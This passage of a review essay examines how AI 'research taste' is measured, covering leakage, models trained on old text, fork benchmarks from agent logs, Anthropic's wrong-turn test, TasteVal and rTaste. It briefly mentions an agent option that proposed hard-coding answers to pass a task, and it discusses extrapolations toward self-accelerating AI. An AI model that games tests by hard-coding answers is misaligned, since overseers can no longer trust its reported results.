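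Agents that worked through the literature in several stages became more persuasive without becoming much better at forecasting. One such agent, using GPT-5.2, scored 0.748 for persuasiveness and 0.640 for agreement with later developments, compared with 0.688 and 0.619 for the model alone. In one case, an agent using another model ranked a project on evaluating embodied AI last because the tools were immature, while the answer key ranked it first for the same reason. The agent's answer scored 0.892 for support in the literature but 0.200 for agreement with what happened. Somebody checking the agent's references would not notice this mistake, because the agent had found the right fact but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

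Developers have begun to cite matches between their systems' hypotheses and later papers as evidence that the systems are good at research. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) links 6.3% of its system's life-science hypotheses to papers from after its cutoff, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. A paper counts as a match if it supplies something concrete that bears on the hypothesis, such as a measurement or a gap in the evidence. This is a much weaker test than whether the paper confirms the hypothesis. Without a rate for human researchers, nobody can tell whether 6.3% is high.

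### Leakage

Leakage is knowledge from after the cutoff that reaches the system through its training data or tools. It can make a test measure memory instead of foresight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment with five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented. A language model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity did in contrast to Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the names were disguised, with 50% expected by chance. The model got relativity right every time, even with the names disguised, because the formula is recognizable whatever the symbols are called.

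The experiment shows that the high score came from recognition, but not that the model has poor judgement, since a physicist might also struggle with a problem stripped of every familiar term. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a similar disguise on a larger scale, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's vocabulary. Simply instructing a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

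Testers can also search the answers for signs of later knowledge. Tian and colleagues checked 5,000 answers from two commercial models for names that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 suspicious mentions, but none turned out to be leakage. This check can't rule out all leakage, because a model that learned in training which topics became popular could rank them correctly without using any later names.

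The simplest defence against leakage is to use a model whose training ended before the cutoff. *IdeaTaste* tested two such models and four newer ones. The older models matched more human ideas, reaching 26% of the human level compared with 14% for the newer ones. Leakage therefore can't explain the older models' matches, but it may still have helped the newer ones.

To avoid leakage, the replay has to start after the model's training ended, which limits how much later research it can cover. If training ended 18 months ago, the replay can cover at most 18 months, which is too short to tell whether most directions were worth taking. An older model allows a longer replay, but people want to test current models.

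### Models that have read only old text

A tester can get a longer horizon by training a new model on old text. If the text ends in 1913, the model has no information about what physicists discovered later, so the tester can score it against more than a century of results.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text takes a lot of work. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the model TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tried to filter out library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes that were added to the scanned books in later decades. Teaching the model to answer questions can also bring in modern knowledge, because the example answers usually come from living people or current AI models. Luo and colleagues allowed only example answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of common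 function words.

Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, shows how easily later information can leak into the training data. Its training text came from physical documents published before the cutoff, yet it correctly names the US president in 1936.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a test of artificial general intelligence. The tester would train a model only on data up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

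The attempts so far have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report based on a feature in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

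*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack the mechanism for this kind of discovery. They can generalise from many examples and work out consequences, but general relativity needed a new explanation when there was little data to generalise from. Hla's result supports this only weakly, because models trained on old text know so little. TypewriterLM answers 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a small modern model. A model with as little knowledge as TypewriterLM would fail to find general relativity even if it had the mechanism Zahavy says is missing.

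Current models also provide some evidence on the other side. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who doubts that today's models can infer general laws from sparse data, calls the disproof a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

A serious attempt at the 1911 test would need a model trained on more research papers, including papers in German and French. TypewriterLM and Talkie both learned from English text, and research papers were a tiny part of TypewriterLM's training text. Einstein and Planck published in German, and the mathematics that general relativity relies on appeared in a 1900 paper that Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote in French.

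If the tester picks the problem, even a success is weak evidence that the model chooses problems well. Much of Einstein's taste lay in deciding that the equality of gravitational and inertial mass needed an explanation, and a prompt that describes his lift thought experiment makes that decision for the model. Failing to find general relativity would not show that the model has worse taste than people, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it. A better test of research taste would be to give the model 40 open problems from 1911 physics and ask it which deserved the most effort. Historians could compare its ranking with where physicists of the time put their effort, and with what came of each problem.

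### Unpublished results and registered forecasts

Testers can use a current model and still limit leakage if they test it on results that nobody has published yet. The best-known case is a test of Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, which let it enter different hosts. In February 2025 they announced that the co-scientist had ranked this explanation first of five within two days of being given the question.

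The result is impressive, but there was some leakage. The title of a 2023 paper by the same group said that these pieces of DNA steal viruses' tails to spread, and the system had access to that paper. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from the viruses of other species. Penadés has said that all the information was already published and that the system put it together.

The case is also a single success that people heard about because it succeeded. Since the scientists had supplied the question, it is evidence about how well the system chooses experiments, not problems. A proper test could ask 50 laboratories for questions they had just answered, including those where the favourite hypothesis turned out to be wrong. The system and outside specialists would rank the same hypotheses before the laboratories revealed their results.

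Registering forecasts now and scoring them later rules out leakage completely, because the papers used for scoring do not exist yet. *IdeaTaste* runs a public leaderboard that scores today's proposals against future papers, and Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts in the same way. The tester has to record the exact model and tools, and should keep the proposals sealed because publishing an idea may lead someone to work on it. Human researchers should register their own choices at the same time, which would also solve the problem of unequal information in *IdeaTaste*. The drawbacks are that testers have to wait, which replays were meant to avoid, and that AI systems will have contributed to a growing share of the papers that count as matches.

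### Estimating the value of different choices

Suppose there is no leakage at all and the tester knows how every past project turned out. The tester could then go beyond matching and estimate how well things would have gone if the AI system had made the choices. Statisticians do this by reweighting the records. For n past projects with outcomes Y, the estimate is

value of the AI's choices = (1/n) × sum of [ Y × (AI's probability of the choice) / (people's probability of the choice) ]

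The tester gives more weight to projects the AI system would have chosen more often than people did, and less to those it would have chosen less often. The tester gets the AI's probability of choosing a project by asking it many times, but has to estimate people's probability from the projects they chose.

In a hypothetical example, people choose between directions A, B and C on 100 occasions. They choose A 80 times and get 16 hits, choose B 20 times and get 6 hits, and never choose C, so their overall hit rate is 22%. For an AI system that always picks B, each A project gets a weight of 0 and each B project a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so its estimated hit rate is 5 × 6/100 = 30%.

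| What the AI system picks | Estimated hit rate | Number of records it effectively rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 20% | 80 |
| A and B equally often | 25% | 64 |
| Always B | 30% | 20 |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% of the time | 21% to 31% | 90, none of them about C |
| Always C | Unknown | 0 |

The system that always picks B looks better than people, but we have only 20 records to judge it by, and its true hit rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The more a system's choices differ from people's, the fewer records there are for judging it.

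A system that picks C a tenth of the time gets 21 percentage points from A and B, plus a tenth of C's hit rate. It beats people if C succeeds more than 10% of the time, but we can't tell from the records whether it does.

The formula fails for a system that always picks C. Every recorded project gets a weight of zero, so a careless tester would report a hit rate of 0%, even though nobody knows anything about C. HINDSIGHT does much the same when it gives an idea a score of zero for matching no paper, because it treats a direction nobody took as if somebody had tried it and failed.

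In real literature, people may have chosen B only when they had an unusually good dataset, and the system's picks would then do worse than the estimate suggests. The tester can correct for this only if the records include the dataset. Many failures also go unpublished. If 40 groups tried B but only 20 published, and all 6 hits were among those 20, B's true hit rate is 15%, which is lower than A's.

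The tester must also decide how finely to divide the directions. Broad categories contain many records each, but an estimate for "reinforcement learning" is of little use for judging a particular project. If the categories are narrow, almost every project is unique and nearly everything the system proposes becomes a C. The low agreement on approaches in *IdeaTaste* suggests this would happen quickly. Reweighting therefore works best for shared lists of fairly broad directions that many people have tried.

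### What agreement with a field can show

Scoring a system on whether its choices match the directions people took, without considering how those directions turned out, gives equal credit for every direction people tried. It therefore can't even detect whether the system chooses better among them. As in any test of agreement, a perfect score would show only that the system chooses as well as people do.

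A low score can reveal poor taste, but only with other evidence, because a system that fails to match the field could be behind it or ahead of it. If blind reviewers also find the unmatched proposals less feasible, as in *IdeaTaste*, the system is more likely to be behind. The evidence of poor taste is stronger when a system repeatedly backs directions that people tried and gave up, because the outcomes of those attempts are on record.

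A system with better taste than the community would sometimes choose problems the community neglected. In the 1990s, Katalin Karikó struggled to get funding for work on messenger RNA as a medicine. That work later led to the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 and earned her a share of the 2023 Nobel prize in medicine. A system that recommended this direction in 1995 would have matched few papers from the next 30 months, while one that recommended popular topics would have matched many.

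The same recommendation would look brilliant over a horizon of 25 years, but by then the tester would be scoring what the direction achieved instead of how many people agreed with it. The tester would also have to count everything else the system recommended in 1995, since a system that proposes a thousand neglected ideas will probably propose a few good ones. This method works only for neglected directions that someone eventually pursued. For the rest, somebody has to do the research, or at least enough of it to see whether the idea is promising.

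## Replaying recorded decisions inside projects

Published papers rarely show how a rejected direction would have turned out, but the records of a single project sometimes do. An AI agent may attempt the same task several times by different routes, or a researcher may give up on one approach after a day and succeed with another. A tester can show the system only the work done before the choice and ask what it would do next. Each question covers one decision within one project, usually which experiment to run. Leakage is also less likely if the project's log is private.

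### Forks in the work of AI agents

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 502 questions of this kind from AI agents' logs. They started with 2,677 attempts at software engineering tasks and 1,132 attempts at AI research tasks, and had a language model search them for forks. A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task that match until they take different directions, after which one succeeds and the other fails. A detour fork comes from a single attempt in which the agent takes one direction, visibly fails, and then succeeds with another. The model described both directions in neutral wording, and the recorded results determined the right answer.

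In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model after somebody corrupted its word embeddings, which raised its loss from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent had just noticed that the embeddings were unusually small. It could either search for the best factor to scale them up by, or retrain them while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining got the loss down to 7.38, while scaling, which had looked like the natural next step, only got it down to 10.15.

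Four other language models then filtered the questions. Pan and colleagues first showed them only the two options and discarded a question as trivial if all four picked the right one. In one discarded question, an option openly proposed hard-coding three answers and leaving the rest blank. Pan and colleagues then showed the four models the whole record, including the results, and kept a question only if all four agreed with its answer. This removed undecidable cases, such as one in which a method was clearly ahead at the fork and lost only because it later ran out of time. Of 4,657 candidate forks, 1,809 passed the first model's own checks, 729 of those passed the filter for trivial questions, and 502 passed the last filter.

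A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the two options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the fourteen models, averaging 59.7% across research and engineering. Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork, as a decisive fact | 158 | 62.3% |
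| Before the fork, as hints | 219 | 42.9% |
| In the first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| In later work | 69 | 21.0% |

Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest made little difference to accuracy, which changed by −0.2 points for one of the two models tested and +2.2 points for the other.

The forks in the last row are the closest to what people usually mean by taste, but luck may explain some of the low scores there. Suppose option A works 70% of the time and option B 40%. When one attempt succeeds and the other fails, A is the successful one only 78% of the time, so even a perfect judge, who always picks A, would score 78%. Pan and colleagues told the first model to reject forks that luck had decided, but it usually had only one run of each branch to judge from. Running each branch ten times from the fork would show much more reliably which is better, and AI executors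 make that practical.

The choices seem to affect results. A small agent solved 14.6% of 41 software tasks on its own and 39.0% when it got the right advice at every fork. When the advice came from a copy of the same model trained on forks from other tasks, the agent solved 33.7%. Some of that gain may come from being told where the difficult decisions were, since the advice described those too.

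The benchmark can't show whether any model chooses better than people, because it has no human score. Two reviewers chose an option on 100 sampled questions before seeing the results, but Pan and colleagues report only the judgements the reviewers made after seeing the results, when 170 of 172 clear answers matched the benchmark's. The best model's score of 59.7% also doesn't measure how often it gets everyday decisions right, because the filters removed many of the easy ones.

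### Running every option

A tester who wants outcomes for all the options can run every one. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, then tested every change in training runs. Five recent models then predicted the results. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.7. All five models underestimated large effects, which matters because the few big improvements contribute most to Δ.

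The experiment also checked whether the choice of model to implement an idea was a confounder. Two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them, so the choice makes little difference on small, well-specified tasks. Again, no human researchers made predictions for comparison.

Some benchmarks of research decisions include no outcomes. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RD-Bench, a set of 2,000 artificial cases, such as whether to continue or abandon a direction, whose answers come from programmed rules. A tiny model trained on such cases scored 89.4%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had not seen the rules, scored 36.4%. The tiny model has learned the rules, but nobody has shown that following them leads to better research.

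### Anthropic's test on human wrong turns

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that compares models with people. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with its coding agent on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It gave various Claude models only the work before that choice and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

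Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. Anthropic says the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison", because it deliberately picked moments when the human's choice had room for improvement. It uses those choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time, which is reasonable. A blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, gives different figures, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Mythos, and concludes that at 50% a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's, which Anthropic does not claim.

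### What an equally good colleague would score

A 50% win rate is the wrong benchmark if the tester keeps only the sessions in which the first researcher erred. Suppose researchers choose the right next step 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A second researcher, no better than the first, is still right in 70% of those sessions and so beats the first at least that often. If the judge picks a winner at random when both are wrong, the second researcher wins 85% of the comparisons. Even a worse researcher, who is right only 60% of the time, would win most of them.

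Some decisions are hard for everyone. Suppose researchers are right 90% of the time on half of their decisions and 50% of the time on the other half, which makes them right 70% of the time overall. Five in six of the first researcher's errors then fall on the hard decisions. If the tester keeps only the sessions where the first researcher was wrong, the second researcher is right in just 57% of them.

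| Who chooses | Right when the first researcher erred | Right when the first researcher was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled, with independent errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Equally skilled, and finds the same decisions hard | 57% | 76% | 70% |
| Less skilled, with independent errors | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Mythos Preview's 64% is based on 129 moments, so its margin of error is about 8 points. That makes it compatible with every row of the table, including the one for a less skilled researcher.

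Keeping only the sessions in which the researcher's choice failed would favour the model even if the researcher's judgement had been perfect. Suppose the researcher always takes an option that works 60% of the time over one that works 40% of the time. In the sessions where the researcher's option failed, the other option would have done better in 40% and worse in none, so a system that always chose the poorer option would look better than the researcher.

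As a check on the judge, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply prefer whatever a model writes. But this check can't rule out hindsight bias, because a judge that considered only how the researcher's step had worked out would also favour the models in the first set and the researchers in the second. The judge must give the proposals some weight, since newer models scored higher on the same moments. Still, seeing what happened later can change a judge's scores a lot. In one experiment in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), the average score a model gave the same actions rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the whole run instead of only what came before.

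Anthropic's two sets of moments allow a rough estimate for decisions in general. If a share q of decisions are wrong turns, the model's overall win rate is

0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

which exceeds 50% only if q is above 68%. The true share is probably much lower. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, used a language model to reconstruct 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning projects. The teams later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%. If 24% of decisions are wrong turns, the model wins 31% of comparisons.

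That figure is crude because the projects were not Anthropic's, a replaced decision may have been sensible at the time, the 20% covers several models, and some of the model's losses may have been near ties. But the figure does not support the idea that Mythos Preview chose better next steps than Anthropic's researchers did.

### Unselected decisions and a second researcher

In a fair version of the test, decisions would be chosen without regard to how they turned out, for example by sampling at random from all the points where a researcher gave the agent a new instruction. A second researcher of similar experience would then see the same log as the system and propose a next step. Ideally, an executor would carry out both proposals. Otherwise, judges who don't know who made each proposal should compare them.

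Comparing the system with a second researcher also corrects for missing information. The first researcher, who ran the session, knows things that are not in the log, such as a colleague's warning over lunch. The second researcher, a newcomer, lacks that knowledge, as the system does, so comparing those two is fairer than comparing either with the first researcher.

Having a second researcher choose at Anthropic's 129 wrong turns would improve the test, but the result could still mislead. In the table, the second researcher and a chooser with independent errors are right equally often overall, but on the first researcher's mistakes the chooser is right 70% of the time and the second researcher 57%. People who share blind spots will do badly on each other's errors, so a system with different blind spots will look better than it is. The test therefore also needs moments that are picked without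 regard to whether the first researcher was wrong.

Such a test would take much less work than a trial of whole research directions. Detecting a 60% win rate would again take about 776 decisions if the two choosers disagree on a quarter of them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, experts took about nine minutes per question. At that rate, the second researcher would need about 120 hours to answer, plus the work of running or judging the disputed steps. That study gave people and an AI system the same questions, but it used only 45 pairs of ideas, so the system's lead over the experts' majority vote was only seven pairs.

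The code histories that Gong, Gu and colleagues collected could supply some of the decisions, since they include choices that teams later dropped. The histories are not a random sample, because every project led to a paper and only about 4% of the papers examined had a usable history. The scoring would also have to change, because a model currently gets credit for matching what the team did next. A tester could instead ask the model to predict which choices the team would keep to the end of the project, although teams sometimes keep bad choices.

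### From days to years

Suppose a system clearly beats the second researcher in the fair test. Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of next-step decisions, so skill at them indicates whether a model could eventually run its own investigation. That seems partly right, because a system that avoids wrong turns would finish projects sooner. Some of the same abilities also help with choosing problems, such as judging whether a plan is feasible or whether a surprising result is a bug.

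But in all of those sessions, a person had already chosen the problem, and the judge assessed each step by whether it helped solve that problem. A system could be excellent at finding out why a training run crashes but unable to tell whether the model was worth training. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter.

The link between choosing well at forks and finishing tasks is uncertain. Across 11 models, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the models' scores at forks and their scores on a standard software engineering benchmark, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.89. On the engineering questions alone, the correlation was 0.37, which is compatible with no relationship. Using skill at forks to predict skill at choosing problems requires a much larger assumption than using it to predict task completion.

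Testers could record how long each decision took to resolve, to help judge whether a system's advantage on decisions inside projects extends to choosing research problems. Some decisions, such as whether to build a new dataset or drop a method, resolve in weeks or months, which puts them between a bug that takes an afternoon and a research programme that takes ten years. If a system beats the second researcher by 15 points on decisions that resolve within a day, by 8 on those that take a week and by nothing on those that take three months, its advantage probably doesn't extend to choosing problems. If the lead stays at 15 points throughout, that would be some evidence that it does, though the longest projects in the records would still be far shorter than ten years.

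## Running small pilot experiments

Records of past projects show results only for the research directions that people pursued. A tester with a few days of computing time can instead give the AI system and human researchers the same small budget, carry out what each proposes, and compare the measured results. This takes far less time and money than a full trial, but it misses any benefits of a proposal that would appear only with a larger budget.

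### How TasteVal works

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a "Researcher", either a model or a person, who describes experiments in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not suggest what to try next. Two monitors reject descriptions too vague to carry out and reports that contain advice. Differences in score should therefore come from designing and interpreting experiments, not from programming.

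The eight tasks are problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret to keep solutions out of AI systems' training data, but they published one task they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a reference point. The Researcher then has to decide what to try in the next few hours, such as removing spam or repeating the scarce Zulu text.

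Each run gets 40 hours of GPU time and can last at most 120 hours. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then attempted one task with the same Coder and budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

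### The compute multiplier

The main result is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score / compute the AI system needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Scores run from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the best expert's final result. Suppose the expert reaches 1 at the end of the 40 hours, while a model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The model's compute multiplier is then 40/20 = 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.7, which the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

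Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), averaged over tasks and six runs per task. This means it needed less than half the experts' GPU time to get equally good results. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The next-best models in the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals included 1.

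This is the best available evidence that an AI system beats people at choosing experiments. The comparison favored the experts, because it used the best of about three expert attempts per task but the average of all the model's runs. A model as good and as variable as the experts would have scored lower than they did.

However, the interval understates the uncertainty. It accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but it treats the experts' results as fixed, when a different 24 experts might have done better or worse. Eight tasks is also a small sample, because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same result, 2.25.

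Weaker communication, as well as weaker taste, may have held the experts back. The monitor rejected about 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for leaving out details, but only about 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Rejections used no GPU time, but the difference suggests that models can write for a model more easily than people can. A laboratory would also let its experts use AI, and TasteVal doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat experts who had that help.

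### Why the two trends differ

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score relative to the expert's, which ignores how quickly a model reached it, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
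|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold while the final score rose by about 60%, probably because of diminishing returns. Early in a run, an hour of experiments can improve the score a lot, but later improvements take much more compute. A slightly better Researcher therefore reaches the expert's final score much sooner.

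Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the expert's score, so the expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher. A model that is always 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4 and a final score of 1.2.

Diminishing returns could also explain why only the multiplier accelerated. In this example, each extra 0.1 in the final score doubles the multiplier. If final scores double every 14.6 months, they might go from 0.25 to 0.5 in one period and from 0.5 to 1.0 in the next. The multiplier would then double 2.5 times in the first period, or once every 5.8 months, and five times in the second, or once every 2.9 months.

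The example uses an invented curve, so it can't show how much of the real acceleration arose this way, but it does show that a three-month doubling is compatible with steady improvement in the quality of results. The compute multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that is short of GPUs. The final score better indicates whether a system finds solutions that the experts missed, and Opus 5.5's lead on that score is small.

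### What the checks found

Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder might have hidden some of the models' ability, since a researcher who writes the code notices things that a report leaves out. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, so the split made no detectable difference.

Clear scoring seems to matter more. Two models attempted four tasks without seeing the scoring function or the validation data, so they had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so the lower figures don't show how models and people would compare if neither had one, as is usually the case in real research.

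Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. It found standard recipes, new combinations of known parts and some modified parts, but no newly invented components. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. None of the experts' submissions counted as invented, so the models were no weaker than people on this measure. A well-defined, forty-hour task probably rewards combining known methods more than inventing new ones.

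The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a gain was real. Training the same model twice with different random starting points gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats did little harm in TasteVal, where scoring has low noise by design, but it could do more harm in fields with noisy measurements.

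TasteVal doesn't measure problem choice at all, because every contestant gets the problem ready-made.

### The extrapolation to AI forecasts

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, self-accelerating progress became much more common in its simulations. Their multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on an index of general AI capability, compared with about 8 points under the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators. Using their trend also moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability that it arrives before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

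They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, that problem choice improves as fast as experiment choice, and that the rate measured on single-GPU tasks also holds for the largest training runs. The last assumption is especially doubtful if part of the acceleration comes from diminishing returns on these tasks, because returns may diminish at a different rate in frontier research.

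### Running the experiments that the agent ranked last

TasteVal runs only the experiments that the Researcher chooses, so nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have produced. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) used small experiments in language processing to find out what such ideas would produce.

1. An AI agent reads a recent paper and its code, searches the literature, and proposes five cheap experiments.
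2. For each experiment it names one measurement and a threshold, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points.
3. It gives the probability that each result will pass its threshold, and ranks the five by how worthwhile they are.
4. A separate executor attempts all five, each with at most 45 minutes on a GPU machine.
5. Three language models judge whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was.

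Kanke used seven papers and six models, each working both as a single agent and as a team. This produced 415 experiments, and the executors completed 412. The auditors and novelty judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent.

The low-ranked experiments matter because the pass rate of the agents' first choices alone gives no information about taste. The other four experiments might pass just as often. In rTaste, 47% of the first choices passed their thresholds but only 29% of the last choices did, so the rankings carried some information about which experiments would come out as expected.

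However, whether an experiment passes its threshold doesn't determine whether it was worth running. Four agents tested the same hypothesis on one paper, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Across the study, half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. An agent could also improve its pass rate by proposing tests with obvious answers.

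Auditors rated the agent's first choice the most valuable of the five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This isn't clear evidence of taste, because the first choice beat the simpler rule of taking whichever experiment the agent wrote down first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. The agent's first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

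Agents may write down their best idea first, so the order of writing may already reflect some judgement. The result shows only that ranking the ideas afterwards had no detectable benefit. But the experiments they wrote first were often obvious. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether researchers would rank their own ideas better. The auditors saw the results before judging value, and two of the three were also contestants. The agents knew every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. Kanke suggests giving agents and people a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, so that their rankings would have consequences.

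### Predicting results without running anything

Someone who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to spend compute on it. Predicting results is therefore part of choosing experiments, and it is easier to test because everyone can answer the same questions.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons between ideas. The trained system outscored specialists on 45 pairs of ideas and was right 77% of the time on the full test of 1,585 newer pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and the other models scored about 50%, even when they could search earlier papers. Training GPT-3.5 on the same comparisons raised its score only to 53.7%, which suggests that the data contain no easy shortcut.

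Published comparisons are biased because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one, so the test on unpublished work is more relevant. In that test, the system predicted whether each idea would beat a standard method. The ideas came from the trial in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out human and AI proposals. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), a sample too small to rule out luck.

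More recent models predict well without special training, as Opus 5.5 did in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Jaffe and Sherburn asked a series of models to predict the exact scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier results from the same run. Repeating the run's last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608 on their scale. Repeated runs of some of the experiments suggested that random variation would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year.

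In rTaste, the agents predicted the results of their experiments better than a simple base rate did, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well. The agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

None of these later studies asked people to make the same predictions. Predicting results accurately also isn't enough to choose problems well. A forecaster who is sure an experiment will succeed may have a good reason to skip it, since nobody would learn anything from the result.

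### Do small results hold at large scale?

A pilot helps choose a direction only if the option that wins on a small budget would also win on a large one. AI developers rely on this assumption when they choose training data, and they have tested it more carefully than researchers in most other fields have.

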